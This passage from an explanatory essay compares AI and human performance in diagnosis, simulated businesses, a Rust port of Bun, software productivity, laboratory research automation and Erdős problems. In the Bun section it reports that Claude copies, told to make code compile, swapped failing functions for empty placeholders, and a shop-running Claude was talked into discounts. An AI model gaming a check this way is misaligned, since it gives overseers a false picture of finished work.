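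*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), which four major publishers of systematic reviews issued jointly, makes authors ultimately responsible for their reviews, including the decision to use AI. Authors can't blame the software if it wrongly excludes a study. The error may also be hard to trace because, as The New Republic notes, some tools select different studies when asked the same question twice.

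AI performance on rare cases is difficult to assess because even large trials contain few of them. A trial the size of MASAI should include only about one woman with a condition that affects one person in 100,000. How the AI handles her case hardly affects its average accuracy, but an institution still needs a plan for such cases.

Leaving rare cases to people isn't necessarily safe. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that AI assistance helped physicians most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, which they had diagnosed least accurately on their own. The physicians also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis because the AI suggested a wrong one, so a doctor with the final say doesn't reliably catch the AI's errors.

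The study's measure of net benefit can be positive even when AI assistance increases the number of wrong diagnoses. It is the share of wrong diagnoses that AI assistance corrected minus the share of correct diagnoses that it led doctors to abandon. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 patients out of 100. With AI, she corrects six of her 20 wrong diagnoses (30 per cent) but abandons eight of her 80 correct ones (10 per cent). The net benefit is 20 percentage points, yet two more patients than before get a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that keeps doctors in charge as a safeguard should therefore count how many patients' diagnoses change from wrong to right with AI and how many change from right to wrong. It should also record how often its doctors overrule the AI and how often they are right to do so.

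## AI doing the work of companies and laboratories

A company has to decide what to make and find customers for it, which is harder to test than a fixed procedure such as reading mammograms. To study how well AI does such work, researchers give agents tasks like those of a company's staff, examine whole projects that AI has carried out, or measure whether an organisation gets more done when it uses AI.

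| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks taken from a company | Whether an agent can do a defined piece of work | Deciding which work is worth doing |
| A whole project | Whether thousands of pieces fit together and work | Whether other projects would go as well |
| An organisation's results | Whether it produces or sells more | How much of the change AI caused |

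Task-based tests are the easiest to repeat when a new model comes out, but an organisation's results are closer to what its owners care about. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development requires direct evidence from inside AI companies, because public benchmarks can't show it.

### Tasks in a simulated company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company and gives agents 175 tasks in software engineering, project management, financial analysis and other office work. The agents browse the company's websites, write code and message colleagues simulated by language models. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on this benchmark, explains that finishing a task requires an agent to use several services, such as a code repository and a chat program, and to deal with the simulated employees.

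Each task has several checkpoints, and an agent gets partial credit for reaching some of them. It therefore matters whether a reported score measures checkpoints passed or tasks completed. An agent that passed three out of four checkpoints on every task would pass 75 per cent of the checkpoints but complete no tasks.

*TheAgentCompany* found that the agents of December 2024 left most of the paper's tasks unfinished, and concluded that they were not close to automating everything, even in a set of well-defined administrative and coding tasks. This is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, whose time horizons are far longer.

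Even a perfect score wouldn't show that agents could run the company, because the benchmark's designers chose the tasks and decided what counts as a good result.

### Running a small shop

Business simulations also test decisions whose effects appear only later. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent stays coherent over a long time. The agents often performed worse as the runs went on.

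Small error rates add up in such a test. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting through each day without a serious mistake has a 74 per cent chance of getting through a month without one, but less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through a year. Its ability to notice its mistakes therefore matters most. A wrong order that loses a shopkeeper a little money if spotted can lose them the business if they base their next ten decisions on it.

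In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a real shop in its office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers, in an experiment called Project Vend. The first version lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A later version with newer models and better tools mostly stopped losing money, though people could still mislead it. Many of the customers worked for Anthropic and enjoyed testing Claude, so an ordinary shop might have been easier to run.

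The simulations have also become harder. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents each run one machine and compete with one another. Other benchmarks simulate a supermarket, or up to four online stores that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so some benchmarks also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

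A simulated profit is hard to compare with a real company's, because it depends on how many customers the designers put into the simulation and what those customers will pay. Comparing AI with people therefore requires results from people who ran the same simulated business. If agents compete in the simulation, each agent's profit also depends on its rivals, so it could fall just because the other agents had improved.

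### Porting Bun in 11 days

The best-documented case of AI doing a whole project is a translation of half a million lines of code. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written it in the programming language Zig, and it had crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of the mistakes that cause such bugs. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to move Bun to Rust.

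| | |
|---|---|
| Size of the original | 535,496 lines of Zig, without comments |
| Time until the new version passed all tests and replaced the old one | 11 days in May 2026 |
| AI workers | About 64 copies of Claude at the peak |
| People | One engineer |
| Cost of using the model | About $165,000 at standard prices |
| Sumner's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year |

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first copy's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

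The copies of Claude needed supervision. Two minutes into the main run, they started interfering with each other's unsaved work. Later, when Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Each time, he responded by changing the instructions rather than repairing the code by hand. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring the process, so the port does not qualify as an example of the automated coder, which would replace the whole coding staff.

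The Rust version of Bun works well enough for everyday use. Willison found it in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer. Sumner reports 19 known cases in which the port broke something that had worked before, all since fixed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig release.

The comparison with human engineers is less certain because it relies on Sumner's estimate, not a timed human team. Sumner knows the code very well, but he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If his estimate is right, the port took about 3% of the calendar time that human engineers would have needed. It was also cheaper than three engineers if each costs more than $55,000 a year and Sumner's own time is left out.

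Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on the port, because it couldn't have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime. The realistic alternative was to keep the Zig version and go on fixing its bugs one by one. The port therefore didn't save Bun three salaries, and a comparison of labour costs leaves out the benefit of AI making worthwhile a project that the team would otherwise have rejected.

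### Why a port is easier than a new product

Claude could use the finished Zig version of Bun to see what every part of the new Rust version should do. Bun also had about 60,000 automated tests, which make more than a million separate checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Each failing test was a small job that one copy of Claude could take on, and a passing test showed that the job was done.

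Mistakes got through in places the tests didn't cover. In Zig, one kind of safety check always runs the code inside it. The Rust check that replaced it looks almost the same, but the compiler removes both the check and the code inside it from the version that users get. One of these checks contained a step the program needed, so a feature for updating web pages during development broke for some users, although it still worked in the developers' test version.

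Creating Bun took much longer than translating it. Sumner wrote the first line in April 2021 and worked on the initial version for a year. He and his team then spent several more years adding features, finding out what programmers wanted and persuading them to switch. The port reused the decisions made during those years, so it doesn't show that one engineer with AI could have created Bun in 11 days.

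Many companies have projects like this, such as replacing old accounting software without changing what it does. But few old systems have a million automatic checks. Without them, somebody would first have to work out what the old system does, including the odd behaviour that customers rely on.

### Code output at one company

Evidence about an organisation's results includes routine work that is not publicised. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product.

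The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected the whole company, which may include some effects of AI that the method can't separate.

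The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Estimates of the average increase after adoption range from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method, and one was not statistically significant. These averages are lower than the main estimate because they include developers' first months with the tools, when the gain was still small.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues point out that none of their checks measures how much the additional code is worth.

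Reviewing the code became the main problem. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to about 84 per cent.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that no employee understands any more. The company also had unusually good conditions, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. He and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

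### From code to products that people use

Code changes are only one step towards the products a company sells. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and measured their output at several stages. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before most people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work on their own.

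| Measure of output | After adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing a product, and seems to disappear by the time products reach users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, although hardly at all in one of the four. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not increased in any of the marketplaces. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate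 these explanations.

The two studies are compatible, because He and colleagues measured a stage in the middle of this chain. In the GitHub study, agents that work alongside a developer raised pull requests by 65 per cent but releases by only 20 per cent. If the same ratio held at the company in He and colleagues' study, its 46 per cent gain in pull requests would mean about 15 per cent more releases. This is only a rough estimate, since a company that runs an online service may update it continuously without formal releases.

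Counting releases may understate the benefit of AI, because a release can contain more improvements than before. The GitHub study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. More of the gain could reach the users of this software, because it doesn't have to attract customers in an app store.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula explains why a large gain in one kind of work can have a small effect on the whole. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and makes it *s* times faster. The rest takes as long as before. The whole then becomes faster by a factor of

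1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*).

If AI makes 60 days of work in a 100-day project ten times faster, that work takes 6 days. The other 40 days don't change, so the project takes 46 days and is about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it could be at most 2.5 times faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 2 times faster | AI makes it 10 times faster | AI does it instantly |
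|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can become. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into a textbook example of this, because human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

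The share *f* has to be a share of time. If programmers used to spend 30 per cent of their time writing code and AI now writes 80 per cent of it, *f* is 0.24 rather than 0.8, and the whole job becomes at most 1.3 times as fast.

The formula assumes that the remaining work doesn't change, but that work can grow. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval. If the other 40 days of the project grew by a fifth, the project would take 54 days and be only 1.9 times faster. The remaining work can also shrink, for example when a company lets software approve routine changes.

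Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which additional code can partly make up for a lack of human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, and infinite for two brands that a buyer finds identical. At 0.25, if the amount of code (*A*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1 and matter equally, output is

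(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and even unlimited code would add hardly anything more. The equal weights are illustrative, and the actual model has several such stages, but the example shows how 17 times as much code could lead to so few additional releases.

The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under the bottleneck formula, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 only if at most 1 per cent of the work remained at human speed. For 100,000, the limit would be 0.1 per cent, so practically all meetings, approvals and negotiations would have to be automated too.

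### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

AI laboratories can use their main product to build its next version. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates different kinds of work on a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

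Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a level 5 system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

Anthropic also tests whether its pace of progress has doubled and stayed doubled. As of September, it had found no sustained doubling. This is compatible with the index's figure of 26 per cent, which measures how much of the work Claude does rather than how fast the models improve. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

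The work on which Claude collaborates matters more because there is so much of it. Suppose that a research project used to take 100 days, and that Claude now leads 26 days' worth of the work, collaborates on 65 and doesn't speed up the other 9. If the work it leads goes five times as fast and the collaborative work 1.5 times as fast, the project takes about 58 days and the pace rises by a factor of 1.7. If the collaborative work goes twice as fast, the project takes about 47 days and the pace more than doubles. The index doesn't measure these speeds, so it can't show whether the pace has doubled.

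Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a newer outside estimate, from a study that METR published after working with Anthropic from August to October 2026. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR estimated that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

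METR is cautious about this figure because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast by comparison. Given these doubts, METR puts the acceleration between 1.3 and 3.

In informal polls, a few of Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They could be right about some of their tasks without contradicting METR, since a 12-fold gain on just over half of the work would speed up the whole by a factor of 1.9. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them.

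### When a laboratory measures itself

Anthropic chose the tasks in its index, supplied the internal records and used its own models to rate the work. A company could gain from a high rating, which impresses investors, or a low one, which reassures regulators. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

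METR's own study of the pace of progress also depended on Anthropic. METR could see unpublished results and interview staff, but Anthropic could censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR therefore warned readers that they would have to rely on its judgement more than usual. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key measurements.

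*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures. One is the capital share of research spending, which would rise if a laboratory spent more on computers and less on staff. It would be harder to manipulate than a rating of who "led" a task, because laboratories already record spending in their accounts. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it would be most useful alongside other measures.

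Anthropic has also studied how AI affects its other departments. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's lawyers now process more contracts and its salespeople close more deals. The agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something. The share of sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

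This study wasn't an experiment either. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out that the company was growing fast and changing its structure at the same time. Salespeople might have closed more deals because more customers wanted Claude. The long waiting times are better evidence of AI's role, since they show directly that the agents could do more if people had time to direct them.

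### What firms have besides skill

A firm also has capital, contracts, the legal authority to act, customers who trust it and knowledge of its own business. Somebody else with the same model and a copy of Bun's code might have produced an equally good Rust version, but that version wouldn't have had Bun's users. In the app marketplaces, a large increase in new apps did not lead to more use, which suggests how much these advantages matter.

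People could arguably give AI systems many of the things a company relies on. An owner can let an agent spend money from an account, place orders in the company's name and read its files. Anthropic gave Claude a real shop to run. Customers' trust in a company can also extend to an AI's work if the company stands behind it. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun.

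Legal authority is harder to hand over completely. If an agent orders the wrong goods, the company still has to pay for them and answer for the mistake in court. Governments can also restrict the AI. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable was unavailable for a time because of American export controls. A firm that relies on one AI supplier can lose much of its workforce in a day through such a decision, which rarely happens with human employees.

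Local knowledge can be difficult to pass on because much of it is in employees' heads. An agent can read the company's files, but it may not learn why a customer always gets a discount or which part of an old program employees are afraid to change. This could be one reason why AI helped so little with old code at the company that He and colleagues studied. Output rose by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

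How a comparison should treat a firm's assets depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to know whether AI manages a business better than people do should give both sides the same money, contracts and records. If they want to know whether an AI-run newcomer could displace an established firm, they should make the newcomer raise its own money and win its own customers.

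## AI and problems that a research community has left unsolved

When an AI solves a problem that mathematicians have left unsolved for decades, it may have outperformed everyone in the field who ever tried, a larger group than any team or institution. It has done so only if the solution is new and correct and people had made a serious effort before. The last condition is easy to overlook, but even an old problem may have had few people working on it.

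### Hard problems and neglected ones

A simple model shows how much depends on earlier effort. Let *h* be the chance of a solution per expert-month (one expert working for one month) and *A* the number of expert-months spent so far. If every month of work is equally likely to succeed, the chance that the problem is still open is

exp(−*hA*).

| Chance of solution per expert-month | Still open after 3 months | After 30 months | After 100 months |
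|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A problem still unsolved after three expert-months could easily belong to any row. After a hundred expert-months, it almost certainly doesn't belong to the first row, because a problem with *h* = 0.001 is about 20,000 times as likely to remain unsolved that long as one with *h* = 0.1.

The number of years since somebody posed a problem is a poor guide to *A*. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the website popularised them, and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Others were famous and had been the subject of numerous papers, such as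 the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

The model also treats each expert-month as an independent try, which overstates the experts' chances. People in one field learn the same methods and often share a hunch about the answer, so their failures are correlated. Erdős's problem 74 is a possible example. It concerns infinite networks of points joined by lines in which, for any *n* points, removing a few of the lines between them makes it possible to colour those points with two colours so that joined points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of removed lines grows with *n*. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved, with an elementary argument, that three colours are always enough if the number grows slowly enough. Anyone who tried to build the suspected network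 would therefore have failed, however many months they spent on it.

### Answers that were already in the literature

In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom corrected him, explaining that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed. Weil deleted his post.

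GPT-5 had therefore done better than one well-informed expert at searching the literature, but it hadn't solved anything that the field had left unsolved. The search was still useful, because researchers can lose track of their field's results when papers are scattered or use different terms for the same idea, which is a kind of process loss. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao saw this kind of time-saving work as AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

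Many cases lie between copying an answer and inventing one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra and said that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Human mathematicians also build on recent ideas, so this doesn't make the results worthless. But if somebody had published a key step a year earlier, most of the decade without progress came before the problem became easier, so it is weak evidence of how hard the remaining step was.

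### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, whose maths competition produced the human team scores discussed earlier, built a test that controls for several of these problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 unsolved problems on his website, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

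Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, only an offline library of papers dated up to 2022. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

A pre-release version of Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) settled none.

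Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. It settled a third conjecture in the same run, but that result didn't count because it cost $405, which was over budget. A somewhat higher limit would have raised the score by half.

Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, including the official run, Astra settled five conjectures. It settled two of them every time it tried, but two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

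Even $220,000 is little compared with what people have spent on these problems. If an expert-month costs $10,000, it would pay for 22 expert-months, or about ten days per conjecture. With *h* = 0.01, which is probably generous for problems that have resisted decades of work, that much human effort would solve about 0.2 of the 68 on average. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that five solutions are an impressive return even after counting the failures.

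The score may also understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release by OpenAI that month. Bloom fixed the list before anyone knew which conjectures would be solved, so nobody could have picked the easy ones afterwards. Epoch also counts solutions by people, but solving a quarter of such a list in about three months is still remarkable.

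### What score did the humans get?

The human score on FrontierMath Erdős is zero because Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved, whereas the selection for ARC-AGI-3 guaranteed a human score of 100 per cent. A model that settles two of the 68 conjectures has done better than mathematicians on those two. That doesn't make it better than them at Erdős problems overall, because the test leaves out the 565 of the 1,217 problems on Bloom's website that no longer count as unsolved.

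The First Proof project, by contrast, uses problems that people have already solved. Its contributors submit problems from their own research whose solutions they haven't published, so an AI can't look them up. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, for 7 of the 10 problems, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. The human score is 100 per cent because the project only includes problems its contributors have solved, and the AI figure is a union score across the four systems.

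Neither score shows whether AI or the field is better at research. A fairer comparison would give both sides problems that are new to everybody and count how many each solves, but good new problems are scarce, and both sides would need enough time.

### Why the number attempted matters

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI presented its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Ten successes in 12 attempts would suggest a much higher chance of solving the next problem than ten in 4,000.

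Unreported failures are less of a problem in mathematics than in forecasting or trading, where a winner may just have been lucky. A correct proof remains correct however many attempts failed before it. But readers need to know about the failures to judge how often the AI succeeds, what a success costs and which kinds of problem it can't handle.

Some projects report how many problems they tried. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better solutions to maths problems. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise a study that ran a proof-searching agent on every Erdős statement then in one public Lean collection.

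| System | Attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 67 problems | Improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 |
| Proof-searching agent | 353 statements | Settled 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Epoch's official run | 68 conjectures | Settled 2 |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 372 groups of results published |

These success rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems differ too much in difficulty. The rate in the last row is also uncertain. If each group of results answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried. But the model may have solved others too, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough.

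OpenAI estimates that an average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used just as much, the total per published group was about 32 hours. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Unlike a success rate, that list would show other mathematicians where the model is weak.

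### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by this unreleased model. They include claimed solutions to famous problems, such as the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

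About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). For the rest, readers have to check the arguments themselves, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of these results could contain errors.

The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch's roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Experts had had only a day to read the 722 manuscripts, so the 0.4 per cent withdrawn is not an error rate. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

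Independent checking has been slow, partly because the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the writer reports that a mathematician colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown away the paper on one of his favourite problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 groups for new mathematical ideas but didn't certify the proofs or run the Lean code, and calls the judgements of novelty provisional.

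*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports on a closer check of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. An AI refereeing tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each, and experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. Flawed proofs of true theorems are common in human mathematics too. In another case, ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong in three reviews of a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro had repaired. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof. The three reviews probably had correlated errors because similar models wrote them.

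### What a Lean check leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement the mathematicians meant. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a geometric object to be two-dimensional and the Lean version omits the requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

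Such mismatches are common even when people take care. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. An AI audit then found mistakes in 11 translations. For another seven, it found the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By early October the public collection that supplied most of the FrontierMath Erdős statements had corrected 511 mistranslations and contained 3,604 statements. Bloom selected or reviewed the statements in Epoch's test, which reduces the risk of mistranslation but doesn't remove it.

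A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to check. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean didn't check the argument that mathematicians will read in the paper.

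Outsiders cannot check some claims that AI has solved an open problem. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until other mathematicians can read the proof, the problem shouldn't count as solved by AI.

### Credit for unpublished work

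Mathematicians who search the literature for an earlier solution can't find work that a team has yet to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A Copenhagen group says that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as reported in the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

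Both accounts can be true, since "helped discover" doesn't mean "discovered alone". But if the group's account is right, its four years of work shouldn't be counted as a failure that Claude then overcame. One full-time researcher would have put in 48 expert-months over that time, which may have removed most of the difficulty. The same ambiguity affects claims about how much laboratory work AI "leads", because someone else may have already done the hardest part of a project that AI finishes.

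Researchers could divide the credit by repeating the last step under different conditions. They could give one copy of the model the group's findings and another only the published literature, and also give the findings to biologists outside the group. If only the copy with the findings succeeded, the findings were essential. If the outside biologists succeeded just as quickly, the model contributed speed or convenience more than insight. The test has to use a model that has not since learned the answer.

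The Navier–Stokes result led to a more serious dispute. Information Age reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denies this.

In a comment quoted by Willison, Tao argues that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions. This would also make it harder to compare AI with a research field, because outsiders would know even less about how much effort researchers had put into a problem and how close they were to solving it.

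### What solving old problems shows about a field

Erdős's problem 1 is one of the best examples of an AI going beyond what a field had achieved. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number in such a set can be. In a set of powers of two, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that reduced this to about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if *n* is large enough. The proof passed the Lean check. People had worked on the problem for decades, and no earlier solution was known.

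Even a result like this compares the AI with the field only at solving a problem that somebody had already stated. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to find problems, for which Erdős was as celebrated as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. Experts also leave some problems open because they judge other work more valuable, and an AI that solves one of these doesn't show that their judgement was wrong.

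AI may already be choosing some questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some questions in the October release, because these were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this and hasn't published the prompts, which could settle it. Even if the model did pose them, it is easier to choose a question one can answer than one that changes what other people work on.

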